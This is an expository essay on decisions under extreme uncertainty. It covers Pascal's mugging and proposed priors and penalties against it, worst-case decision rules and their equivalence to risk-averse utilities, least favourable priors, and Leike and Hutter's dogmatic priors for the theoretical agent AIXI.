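Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they add the same expected loss to every option and give no reason to choose one over another.

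The critics are right about the infinity, but we still cannot determine from limited data how likely the worst outcomes are, so conclusions about them depend heavily on assumptions. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

### Pascal's mugging

A floor on consumption works because a person can only become so poor. Harms that add up over victims, or over days of suffering, have no such limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used this in a 2007 thought experiment that LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* describes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each added arrow repeats the operation before it. Even with three arrows, the number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so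 on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the agent's disutility is proportional to the number of deaths, the expected loss from refusing is the number of victims times the probability that he is telling the truth. The agent should therefore pay unless that probability is almost inconceivably small.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, works through a smaller version in which the mugger makes a promise. If he makes a threat instead, he demands Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and threatens him with 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good. Pascal gives the mugger a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of being able and willing to carry this out. The expected loss from refusing is therefore equivalent to 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He isn't risk-averse, and all the quantities are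 finite.

In Bostrom's story, Pascal commits himself to a probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant, before the mugger names the reward. Earlier, he is more careful and gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning 20,000. An agent could likewise assign lower probabilities to larger magical rewards, but for this to work, the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the reward grows.

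### Short descriptions of enormous harms

*Solomonoff induction*, a standard formal way to assign priors, makes simpler hypotheses more probable. It measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and roughly halves the prior for each extra bit. A 100-bit hypothesis has a prior of about 2^(−100), or 8 × 10^(−31).

A prior that halves with each extra bit of description does not penalise large death tolls enough, because a number like 10^100 has a very short description. A 100-bit hypothesis involving 10^100 deaths contributes about 8 × 10^69 expected deaths. If the agent decides that magic is complicated and needs another million bits to describe, the prior falls by a factor of about 10^301,030. But the mugger can then replace 10^100 with 10^(10^100), which takes only a few more bits, and the expected number of deaths is again enormous.

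A stricter penalty on the length of hypotheses doesn't help if the agent can compute the penalty. A hypothesis of the form "a powerful being causes as many deaths as the output of program *X*" is longer than *X* by only a constant. The largest number that a program of a given length can print before halting grows faster than any computable function of that length. So for any computable penalty, some of these hypotheses describe harms large enough to outweigh it.

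Peter de Blanc proved a related result in 2007. In LessWrong's summary, the theorem applies to an agent that gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero, and whose utilities are finite but unboundedly large over certain inputs it could receive from its environment. Every option then has an undefined expected utility. Such an agent cannot even conclude that it should pay the mugger, because it cannot compare paying with refusing. The second condition limits the theorem's scope, since an agent may care about strangers whose deaths it would never observe. According to LessWrong, people sometimes misread the proof as showing that every agent with an unbounded utility function is inconsistent.

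### Penalising power over others

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the prior for a different reason. If 3^^^^3 people exist and one of them controls the fate of all the others, almost everyone is a potential victim. An agent should therefore think it extremely unlikely that it is the one in control. This *leverage penalty* divides the prior by roughly the number of people the agent could affect.

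The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* gives a simple version of the penalty, in which the chance that someone can affect 10^*n* people is about 1 in 10^*n*. The mugger then gains nothing by adding victims, because the expected number of deaths stays at about one. Most people would still pay five dollars to prevent one expected death, so the agent also needs its ordinary doubts about magic to refuse. The penalty alone doesn't make the total finite either, since every value of *n* adds about the same amount. Multiplying the penalty by the complexity prior solves this, because the complexity priors of all hypotheses add up to at most 1.

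Yudkowsky objected that the penalty stops even strong evidence from persuading the agent. Suppose the stranger opens a portal in the sky and takes the agent on a tour of other universes for several days. If everything the agent sees and hears amounts to 10^12 bits, it can multiply the odds in the stranger's favour by at most 2^(10^12), or about 1 followed by 300 billion zeros. That is far too small to overcome a penalty of 1 in 3^^^^3, so the agent returns as sure as ever that nobody is in danger. If the tour would convince the agent, Bayes' rule implies that its prior for the stranger's claim was at least about 1 in 2^(10^12), and the stranger could have outweighed that prior by naming a larger number.

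A defender of the penalty can accept that the tour is good evidence of the stranger's strange powers, but argue that the agent can still doubt the number of victims, which it has no way to count. The penalty is also harmless at ordinary scales. An astronomer who might save ten billion people by reporting an asteroid starts with a penalty of 1 in ten billion. About 34 bits of evidence can overcome that penalty, and a good set of observations contains far more.

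A worse problem for the penalty is that it depends on the number of people affected. Bostrom's mugger affects only Pascal, who stands to gain a quadrillion or more days of life, so there is no large population in which Pascal would be unusual. To cover this case, the agent would have to penalise large amounts of happiness or suffering directly, and Hanson's argument about special positions gives no obvious reason to do that.

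### Opposite threats and plain disbelief

Another reply leaves each probability unchanged and looks for a matching threat that favors the opposite choice. Critics of Pascal's wager point out that a rival god might punish belief. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" version of this objection. An agent can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if there are many other, less noticeable chances of similar rewards for choosing otherwise. In the case of the mugger's threat, perhaps some unseen being will kill the same number of people if the agent *does* pay.

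The two chances cancel only if they are exactly equal. Suppose paying prevents 10^100 deaths with a probability of 10^(−20) and causes as many with a probability smaller by one part in a million. The difference in probability is only 10^(−26), but multiplied by 10^100 deaths it comes to 10^74 deaths prevented in expectation, so the agent should pay.

Sometimes there is good reason to expect exact cancellation. Helping someone across a street might lead to a hurricane years later through a long chain of small effects, but so might not helping, and nothing favours one possibility over the other. The mugger's case is different because he has said what he will do. His statement may be very poor evidence, but it is hard to see why it should count for nothing at all. In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, quoted in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Hanson suggested a low correlation between mass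 harm and what a random person claims to be able to bring about, but cancellation would be exact only if the correlation were zero.

Some people would insist that the mugger is lying. A larger threat is indeed more likely to be a lie, because a liar can name any number, while an honest person can only threaten what he is able to do. But experience with liars does not show that the chance of honesty falls as fast as 1 in *N* when the threat is against *N* people, and unless it falls that fast, the mugger can still win by raising *N*. Assigning his threat a probability of exactly zero would stop him, even if the threat were infinite. But as Hájek and Jackson note about God's existence, complete certainty seems dogmatic when the evidence is not that decisive. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so the agent would remain certain that the mugger was lying whatever he went on to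 demonstrate.

### Outlandish threats and ordinary long shots

Any remedy must also still allow ordinary precautions. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and argues that probabilities of this size shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* similarly distinguishes a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs from the general problem of unlikely, high-stakes outcomes.

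Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, illustrates the distinction with two offers that have the same expected value. In one, a shifty man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic in return for pocket change. In the other, a warlord offers, for the same price, to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would ignore the first offer and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our understanding of how the world works, whereas magic would force us to abandon that understanding.

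Kaczmarek first considers letting agents ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their picture of the world, but finds that this goes wrong when they are unsure which picture is correct. Suppose someone has a device in her garage that would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and she thinks the two theories are equally likely. The disaster is outlandish according to the rival theory, but it would still be wrong for her to switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore counts an outcome as outlandish only if the agent gives very little total credence to the models of the world in which it occurs. The agent may ignore such outcomes but doesn't have to.

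This explains well why the two cases feel different. But it keeps the agent's prior and changes the decision rule, which now lets the agent leave some outcomes out of the calculation. The rule also needs a threshold for "very little credence", and it could lead an agent to ignore real dangers. An unprecedented disaster may depend on physics that most experts doubt, and the rule would let the agent disregard it for that reason alone.

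### Can a prior be sane whatever the utilities?

In general, we cannot choose a sensible prior without considering the utility function. For any prior that gives positive probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on to infinitely many possibilities, some utility function makes the expected loss infinite. One such function assigns the possibilities losses of 1/*p*₁, 1/*p*₂, 1/*p*₃ and so on, so each adds 1 to the expected loss.

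The same dependence appears in the climate model. Suppose the society replaces its prior over *s* with one proportional to *e*^(−*s*²), which makes large values of *s* far less likely. The value contributed by each *s* grows as *e*^(γ²*s*²/2). With γ = 1, the prior shrinks faster than this value grows, so the expected value is finite. A more risk-averse society with γ = 2 and the same prior would get an infinite expected value. A firm upper limit on *s* would keep the expected value finite for every γ, but no amount of data could then persuade the society that *s* was above the limit.

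An agent with unbounded utilities that wants to stay open to evidence must therefore check its prior against its utility function. This doesn't have to violate Savage's rule that the size of a prize shouldn't affect which event one bets on, since the agent can choose its prior once and keep it. But if it calls a harm improbable only because believing in it would be inconvenient, its probabilities no longer reflect the evidence. The penalty is defensible to the extent that facts about the world support it, such as how rarely one person holds power over many or how easily a liar can exaggerate.

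Such facts are enough to judge a threat against a million people, and probably one against ten billion, but not one against 3^^^^3. An agent cannot determine from anyone's observations whether the chance that the mugger is honest is 1 in 3^^^3 or far below 1 in 3^^^^3, yet it should pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

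## Worst-case decision rules and the priors they imply

An agent that cannot tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in a million or one in a thousand can follow a *worst-case-weighted rule* without settling on a figure. Such a rule gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities do. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several of these rules. Some lead to the same choices as a paranoid prior, and one leads to the same choices as an extremely risk-averse utility function.

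### Six rules and one gamble

The earlier gamble gains 1 unit of utility but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000, while refusing gives 0. The gamble's expected utility is about 0.999. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with these utilities refuses only if it puts the chance of the loss at 1 in 1,001 or more.

A *maximin* agent refuses the gamble however unlikely the disaster is, and it would also refuse if the loss were 0.01.

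*Maxmin expected utility* is less drastic. If *C* is the agent's set of priors, the value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility under any prior *P* in the set:

*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)].

The agent refuses the gamble if any prior in *C* puts the chance of disaster above 1 in 1,001. This rule is ordinary expected utility if *C* contains a single prior, and maximin if *C* contains every possible prior.

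*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives this rule from axioms. It weakens independence to apply only when two options are each mixed with a third whose result is the same in every state. It also adds *uncertainty aversion*: an agent who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of two urns illustrates the reason for this axiom. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other contains 50 of each. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the second urn. Tossing a coin to pick the colour makes the chance of winning one half even with the first urn, which removes the uncertainty they disliked.

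Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the agent's preferences determine *C* uniquely, as long as *C* is closed and convex and the agent isn't indifferent between all options. But a set inferred from preferences need not match the range of probabilities that the evidence supports, because it may also reflect the agent's fear.

A simpler rule keeps one prior and gives a small extra weight ε to the worst outcome. An option's value is then (1 − ε) × its expected utility + ε × its lowest utility. For the gamble, this is (1 − ε) × 0.999 − 1,000ε, which is negative when ε exceeds about 0.001.

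*Conditional value at risk*, a measure common in finance, is an option's average result over the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 0.1%, the disaster makes up one thousandth of those cases and contributes −1 to the average, while the other cases contribute +0.999. The average is −0.001, so the agent refuses. Both this rule and the ε rule are maxmin expected utility with particular sets of priors.

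The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* applies a function *r* to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For an option with two outcomes, where *p* is the chance of the better one, the value is

*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)].

With more outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst one and adds each successive improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p* gives ordinary expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, the gamble is worth −1,000 + 1,001 × 0.999999^*k*, which becomes negative when *k* reaches about 1,000.

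The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the *multiplier rule* in 2001. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes an agent with a best guess *q* about the probabilities that it does not fully trust. The agent considers every alternative *p* but adds a charge for alternatives far from *q*:

*V* = min over *p* of { E_*p*[*u*] + θ*R*(*p*‖*q*) }, where *R*(*p*‖*q*) = E_*p*[log(*p*/*q*)].

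*R* is the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far *p* is from *q*. A high θ heavily penalizes departures from the best guess, so it represents trust in that guess. With θ = 100, the minimum occurs where the chance of disaster is about 2.2%. Expected utility there is −20.8 and the penalty θ*R* is 19.6, so the gamble is worth −1.2 and the agent refuses. With θ = 200, the minimum occurs where the chance is only about 0.015%, so the gamble is worth 0.97 and the agent accepts. The agent starts to refuse when θ falls just below 110.

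In a related version, the agent considers only priors within a fixed relative entropy of its best guess and gives them all equal standing. This is another case of maxmin expected utility, and the agent refuses the gamble once the entropy limit exceeds about 0.006. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connects these rules to robust control, a branch of engineering that designs systems to work even when the engineer's model is somewhat wrong.

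The table shows the results of applying each rule to two other bets, with the rule set at the point where the agent begins to refuse the original gamble. In the first bet, the agent can gain 1 but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a loss. In the second, it has a 1% chance of losing 1 and otherwise wins a prize.

| Rule | Agent refuses the original gamble when | Loss that makes it refuse at one in a trillion | Prize needed to accept a 1% chance of losing 1 |
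|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | never | 1 trillion | 0.010 |
| Maximin | always | any | no prize is enough |
| Extra weight on the worst case | ε is above 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| Conditional value at risk | α is below 0.1% | 1 billion | no prize is enough |
| Buchak's rule, *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k* | *k* is above 1,000 | 1 billion | 23,000 |
| Multiplier rule | θ is below 110 | 2,500 | 0.010 |

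Agents that agree about the original gamble can therefore disagree sharply about others. With *k* = 1,000, an agent following Buchak's rule could not live an ordinary life, since it would refuse a 99% chance of winning 20,000 units if it had a 1% chance of losing 1 unit. Yet the rule multiplies very small probabilities by only about 1,000, so a fixed loss stops mattering once it is unlikely enough. An agent that gives the worst case an extra 0.1% of the weight behaves almost normally from day to day, but it fears a one-in-a-trillion disaster almost as much as a one-in-a-million one. The multiplier agent also behaves normally when the stakes are small. However, when the chance of disaster falls a millionfold, the loss needed to make it refuse rises only from 1,000 to 2,500, so it is easy to exploit by inventing larger threats.

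### Maximin as a reply to the least favourable prior

Maximin uses no probabilities, but an agent that maximises expected utility with the right prior can make the same choice. Statisticians usually explain this as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. In one of the two orders of play that Kempthorne (2016) considers in *Minimax Procedures*, Nature chooses the probabilities after seeing the agent's choice, and puts all the weight on the states where that choice does worst. If the agent accepted the gamble, Nature would make disaster certain.

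If Nature moves first, it chooses a *least favourable prior*, one under which the agent's best available expected utility is lowest. The agent can always get 0 by refusing the gamble, so its best expected utility is never below 0, and it equals 0 whenever the probability of disaster is at least 1 in 1,001. Every prior in that range is therefore least favourable, and refusal, the maximin choice, is optimal against all of them.

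The same is true in general if there are finitely many states and the agent can choose at random between options. Henrik Hult's lecture notes on decision theory prove it with a geometric argument, which is easiest to follow with two states. Let *v* be the highest utility that the agent can guarantee in both states, and let *m* be an option that guarantees it. (For a random mixture of options, "utility" here means its average utility in each state.)

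We can draw each option as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the two states. The options form a convex region, because a random mixture of two options is also an option and lies on the straight line between them. No option lies in the quadrant of points that give more than *v* in both states, since *v* is the most the agent can guarantee. A straight line therefore separates the options from the quadrant. Some weighted sum of the two coordinates is constant along that line and larger on the quadrant's side. Neither weight can be negative, because increasing the coordinate it multiplies would then lower the sum without limit, and part of the quadrant would be on the wrong side of the line.

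If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, they form a prior, and the weighted sum is expected utility under that prior. The corner of the quadrant is the point (*v*, *v*), so every option on the other side of the line has an expected utility of at most *v*. Option *m* gives at least *v* in both states, so its expected utility is exactly *v* and no option beats it. The prior is also least favourable, because *m* has an expected utility of at least *v* under any prior. With more than two states, a flat surface replaces the line.

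The argument fails if the agent cannot randomise. Suppose a snake of one of two species has bitten someone, and each venom has its own antidote. The right antidote has a utility of 1, the wrong one has a utility of 0, and a weak general treatment has a utility of 0.2 in either case. A maximin agent that cannot randomise picks the general treatment. This choice does not maximise expected utility under any prior, because one of the species must have a probability of at least one half, which gives its antidote an expected utility of at least 0.5. If the agent can toss a coin to choose the antidote, it can guarantee an expected utility of 0.5 whichever species it was, and the toss maximises expected utility under a prior of one half for each species.

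### What a least favourable prior depends on

A least favourable prior can be very far from anything the evidence suggests. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, works through the problem of estimating how often an event happens from *n* trials, when the penalty is the square of the error. If the event occurred *X* times, the estimate with the smallest worst-case penalty is

(*X* + √*n*/2)/(*n* + √*n*).

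After 100 trials without a disaster, an agent using this formula estimates the disaster rate at 4.5%. After a million, it still estimates about 1 in 2,000. A beta prior centred on one half produces these estimates. For *n* = 100, this prior gives only about a one in 80 million chance that the true rate is below 1%.

This prior concentrates on rates near one half because those are the hardest to estimate. It also changes with the number of trials the agent plans to run, although planning more trials provides no evidence about disasters. If the penalty is the squared error divided by *rate* × (1 − *rate*), a uniform prior becomes least favourable and the best worst-case estimate is *X*/*n*, which is zero after a record with no disasters. A least favourable prior depends on the penalty and the available choices, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a cautious reading of the evidence.

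With infinitely many possible states, there may be no worst prior. In Hoff's example, an agent estimates the mean of a bell curve, and widening the prior always makes the agent's position worse. If the variance is also unknown and has no upper limit, every estimate has an infinite worst-case penalty, so the rule can't choose between them. Weitzman's argument about climate change also began with an unknown variance.

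### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a broader result linking choices to priors. An option is *admissible* if no other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald's *complete class theorem* implies that, with finitely many states and random mixtures allowed, every admissible option maximises expected utility under some prior. In many infinite problems, an admissible option is at least a limit of options that do. The proof of the finite case uses the same kind of geometry, with a line separating the available options from everything that would improve on the admissible one.

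The fact that some prior supports a cautious choice is weak evidence in its favour, because some prior also supports any given reckless choice that isn't wasteful. Maximin can also allow wasteful choices. If one option gives 0 in both states and another gives 0 in a disaster and 1 otherwise, a maximin agent is indifferent between them. Hoff shows that maximin allows waste only when several options tie for the best worst case.

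The simplest example of the theorem is an alarm. Suppose either a disaster is coming or it isn't, and the agent must decide whether to sound the alarm after seeing some evidence. Hult's notes prove that the admissible policies all compare how probable the evidence would be if a disaster were coming with how probable it would be otherwise, and sound the alarm when the ratio exceeds some threshold. For an expected-utility maximiser, the threshold is

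(prior odds against disaster) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed disaster).

Suppose we observe that an agent's threshold is 100. It may think the odds against disaster are 100,000 to 1 and a missed disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, or it may think the odds are 100 to 1 and the two mistakes are equally bad. The alarm would sound in the same cases either way, so we can't tell from its behavior which of these the agent believes.

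### Why no single prior reproduces maximin

The least favourable prior in the theorem depends on the options at hand, but an agent's actual prior has to serve for other choices too. Suppose again that an agent can take a gamble that gains 1 or, if disaster strikes, loses *L*. An expected-utility maximiser refuses only if it puts the chance of disaster at 1/(1 + *L*) or more. That threshold is about 0.1% if *L* is 1,000, 50% if *L* is 1 and 99% if *L* is 0.01. A maximin agent refuses at every *L* above zero. An expected-utility maximiser with a single prior would do the same only if that prior made disaster certain.

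If the states are swapped, an agent who accepts gains 1 if the disaster happens and loses *L* if it doesn't. The maximin agent again refuses at every *L*. An expected-utility maximiser would do the same only if its prior made the disaster impossible, so no single prior can match both refusals. Maximin is therefore not expected-utility maximisation with an extremely pessimistic belief. Its *effective prior*, the probabilities that would lead an expected-utility maximiser to the same choice, changes with the options.

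The swapped bet is also a practical test of whether someone who fears a flood is convinced that it is coming. A person with that conviction should be eager to bet on the flood, so someone who refuses to bet on either side, however good the odds, fears it for some other reason.

### When pessimism and risk aversion give the same ranking

The multiplier agent makes the same choices as an ordinary agent with one fixed prior, even though it seems to change its beliefs for each option by looking for the most damaging probabilities.

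To see why, let *Z* = E_*q*[*e*^(−*u*/θ)]. For any option, construct new probabilities *p*\* by multiplying the original probability of each state by *e*^(−*u*/θ) and dividing by *Z*. This makes bad states likelier and good ones less likely. Taking logarithms gives *u* = −θ log(*p*\*/*q*) − θ log *Z*. If we substitute this into the quantity that the agent minimises, we get

E_*p*[*u*] + θ*R*(*p*‖*q*) = −θ log *Z* + θ*R*(*p*‖*p*\*).

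Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The minimum is therefore at *p* = *p*\*, and the option's value is

*V* = −θ log E_*q*[*e*^(−*u*/θ)].

This value rises whenever E_*q*[−*e*^(−*u*/θ)] rises. The multiplier agent therefore ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would with the original prior *q* and the more risk-averse utility function −*e*^(−*u*/θ). This is constant absolute risk aversion again, applied to utility instead of money.

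With θ = 100, the new function gives refusal a value of −1, the gain −0.990 and the disaster −22,026. The loss from refusal to the disaster is about 2.2 million times as large as the step from refusal to the gain, which is more than enough to justify refusing when the chance of disaster is one in a million. The same choices can be described as paranoia, where the agent fears a 2.2% chance of losing 1,000, or as extreme risk aversion, where it fears a one-in-a-million chance of losing 2.2 million.

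However, the pessimistic probabilities are not always an effective prior, so treating *p*\* as an agent's beliefs can lead to wrong predictions about its choices. With θ = 120, *p*\* puts the chance of disaster at about 0.42%, and an ordinary maximiser who believed that would refuse. The multiplier agent accepts because the penalty for departing from its best guess is larger than the expected loss under *p*\*.

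Strzalecki proved that relative entropy is the only penalty that allows both descriptions. Other rules of the same general form, including maxmin expected utility, replace θ*R*(*p*‖*q*) with a different penalty. When at least three states matter to the agent, the multiplier rule and expected utility are the only rules of this form that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. Agents that violate the principle can abandon their own plans as they learn more.

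Economists have used the equivalence to reinterpret a puzzle about the stock market. Shares have earned so much more than safe bonds that standard models can explain the gap only if investors are extraordinarily risk-averse. According to QuantEcon's tutorial *Doubts or Variability?*, Thomas Tallarini's model from 2000 needed a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50 or 75, depending on how consumption is assumed to grow. Robert Lucas objected that no one has found coefficients that high in people's investments, their insurance or the extra pay for jobs with uncertain earnings.

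Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) proposed in *Doubts or Variability?* that the coefficient instead measures doubt about the model of the economy. On this interpretation, a coefficient that looks absurd as a measure of risk aversion can reflect a fairly modest worry. We calculate from QuantEcon's estimates that, if consumption growth is unpredictable from one quarter to the next, an investor with a coefficient of 50 behaves like one with ordinary logarithmic utility who fears that consumption will grow by about 1.5% a year instead of 2%.

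*Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a consumer who is unsure which of several models is right and leans towards one in which growth faces long-lasting risks. QuantEcon describes another consumer who holds that pessimistic belief as a fixed prior. The two value assets the same way for a given path of consumption, but if the path changes, the fixed prior needed to match the first consumer's valuations may change too.

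### Utilities that depend on the state

Pessimism and strong preferences can lead to the same choices even when an agent simply maximizes expected utility. If the agent's utility function varies with the state, the expected utility of an option is the sum of *p*_*s* × *u*_*s* over all states *s*. Multiplying the utilities in one state by 1,000 and dividing its probability by 1,000 leaves the product unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then multiplies every option's total by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

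Two homeowners live beside a river. One puts the odds against a flood at 99 to 1 and cares equally about what happens to her whether or not the river floods. The other puts the odds at 99,000 to 1 but cares 1,000 times as much about what happens to him if it floods as if it doesn't. They will agree about every policy and every bet, including bets that pay out if the river floods. If a forecast multiplies both homeowners' odds of a flood by ten, they will still agree.

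There are obvious reasons to care more about outcomes in one state than in another. A thousand dollars is worth more to someone who has just lost their house in a flood, and it may be worth nothing to someone who died in the flood.

Savage's axioms do not remove the ambiguity between probability and utility. They require outcomes to keep the same order of desirability in every state, but multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number leaves that order unchanged. Savage's proof yields a single prior only because he also assumed that utility has the same scale in every state, which is a convention about how to describe the agent. Inferring a paranoid prior from an agent's choices therefore depends partly on that convention.

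### Evidence that could separate them

Choices about events with known chances can help distinguish a multiplier agent from one that is merely risk-averse, as Ellsberg's urns show. Suppose a bet pays 100 units of utility or nothing. A multiplier agent with θ = 100 trusts the known urn and values a bet on it at 50, but it values a bet on the unknown urn at only 38. With θ = 200, it values the bet on the unknown urn at about 44. A merely risk-averse agent, which applies the utility function −*e*^(−*u*/100) to every kind of uncertainty, values both bets at 38. Strzalecki points out that choices between bets on unknown chances alone cannot tell these agents apart, but the amount an agent will give up to switch urns reveals θ.

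The gamble about disaster works the same way. If the one-in-a-million figure is as reliable as a count of balls in an urn, the multiplier agent has no reason to doubt it and accepts the gamble, even with θ = 100, while the risk-averse agent still refuses. Known odds would also distinguish the two homeowners, if both adopt those odds as their beliefs. That is an assumption about how people form beliefs, which we cannot check from their choices alone. We can also rarely offer anyone a catastrophe at known odds, so the answers would usually be hypothetical.

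Some patterns of choice can't be explained by either a strange prior or a strange utility function. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) describe someone who prefers a small benefit for sure to a lottery with a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing and a 98% chance of the small benefit, but who also prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. As with Allais's lotteries, if the person accepts these odds, both preferences can't maximize expected utility under any utility function. Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² allows both if the large benefit is, say, ten times as good as the small one.

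Buchak regards such an attitude to risk as a judgement about how to pursue one's goals, distinct from beliefs about the world and desires for particular outcomes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh support part of this with an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, both have the preferences above. One policy gives Ann the sure benefit and Bob the 1% chance of a large one. The other gives Ann the lottery and Bob the 2% chance of a small benefit. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But if we correlate the chances suitably, the two policies always produce the same benefits and differ only in who receives them, so an impartial official should be indifferent. If attitudes to risk were part of what is good for people, the first policy would be better for both Ann and Bob yet no better overall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that such attitudes probably do not reflect people's interests. This matters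 when one person takes risks on behalf of others. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the conclusion against an argument that risk aversion could favour human extinction.

Another way to judge a pessimistic model is to ask, as Barillas and colleagues do, how often someone with the available data would mistake it for the agent's best guess, or the reverse. If the two are hard to tell apart, the pessimism is a reasonable doubt. For the investor who fears 1.5% growth instead of 2%, QuantEcon's estimates and 235 quarters of data imply a mistake about 3% of the time. The fear is not absurd, but the data count fairly strongly against it.

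The test reveals more about a disaster when people have already run the risk many times. With θ = 100, the multiplier agent treats a one-in-a-million disaster as though it had a 2.2% chance. If people have taken the same gamble 200 times without a disaster, the 2.2% figure is hard to defend, because at that probability only about one in 80 series of 200 gambles would be free of disaster. If they have taken it once without a disaster, the outcome is little evidence for either figure over the other.

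## How fearful agents learn and plan over time

An agent that refuses every gamble it fears never finds out how those gambles would have turned out, so experience cannot correct any fears that are excessive.

Suppose an agent is again offered the gamble that gains 1 unit or, in a disaster, loses 1,000. It gives a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5 to a disaster risk of 1 in 100 and 0.5 to a risk of 1 in a million. The average risk is about 1 in 200. The agent accepts only if this average is below 1 in 1,001, so it refuses. It learns nothing about the risk by refusing, so it refuses the next time as well.

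The agent can also learn by watching other people take the same gamble. Each safe outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the higher risk by about 0.99, because a safe outcome is about 1% less likely if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is lower. The agent accepts the gamble once those odds fall below about 0.11 to 1, which takes 219 safe outcomes. A far more fearful agent, one that started out 99.9% sure of the higher risk, would need 907, only about four times as many. Statisticians say that priors "wash out" when agents with very different starting points come to agree as they see more evidence.

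An agent could also take the gamble as an experiment. Suppose it plans to keep accepting until the first disaster. If the risk is 1 in 100, it will lose about 900 units on average. If the risk is one in a million, it will gain nearly 1 unit each time. If the agent considers the two risks equally likely, the experiment is worthwhile when it expects to face the gamble more than about 900 times. With fewer opportunities, an agent that maximises expected utility does best to decline the gamble, even though it then won't learn which risk is the real one.

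### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that fear can last indefinitely even in an agent that plans far ahead and rules out no computable environment. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It maximises its expected total reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future. It starts with a *universal prior*, which gives every computable environment a probability above zero. There are many such priors, because the simplicity of a hypothesis is measured by the length of a program, which depends on the programming language.

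To build a *dogmatic prior*, choose any computable policy π, meaning a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. Let ξ be the forecast of an ordinary universal prior. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new forecast is

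ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights do not have to add up to 1. Rescaled, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.) The new prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some of its original weight.

ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys π, so nothing it sees can shift its credence from one to the other. Let *V* be the reward that ξ predicts for obeying, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward at every step. Departing earns nothing if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore obeys whenever *V* is greater than ε, and can depart only if it expects almost no reward from obeying.

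With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell. It will keep to a routine that gives a reward of 0.02 per step even if some alternative would give 1. An agent with a better routine needs much less fear to keep to it. If the routine gives 0.9, the agent only has to assign a probability of just over 10% to hell, because no alternative can give more than 1.

With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior cuts the weight of each ordinary hypothesis by a factor of only 200. A few informative observations could offset this reduction, but the agent never gets them because it would first have to disobey.

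The claim that enough evidence removes a prior's influence therefore holds for what the agent observes, but not for the results of actions it never takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. But suppose it is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence, and its dogmatic prior favours a policy that gets every third bit right. It will be right a third of the time forever, while random guessing would be right half the time.

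Leike and Hutter note two exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts the bits well, because it ignores the risk of hell later on. A sufficiently patient agent also learns to act optimally if every environment it considers has finitely many states and lets it reach any state from any other. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so none can trap the agent in hell.

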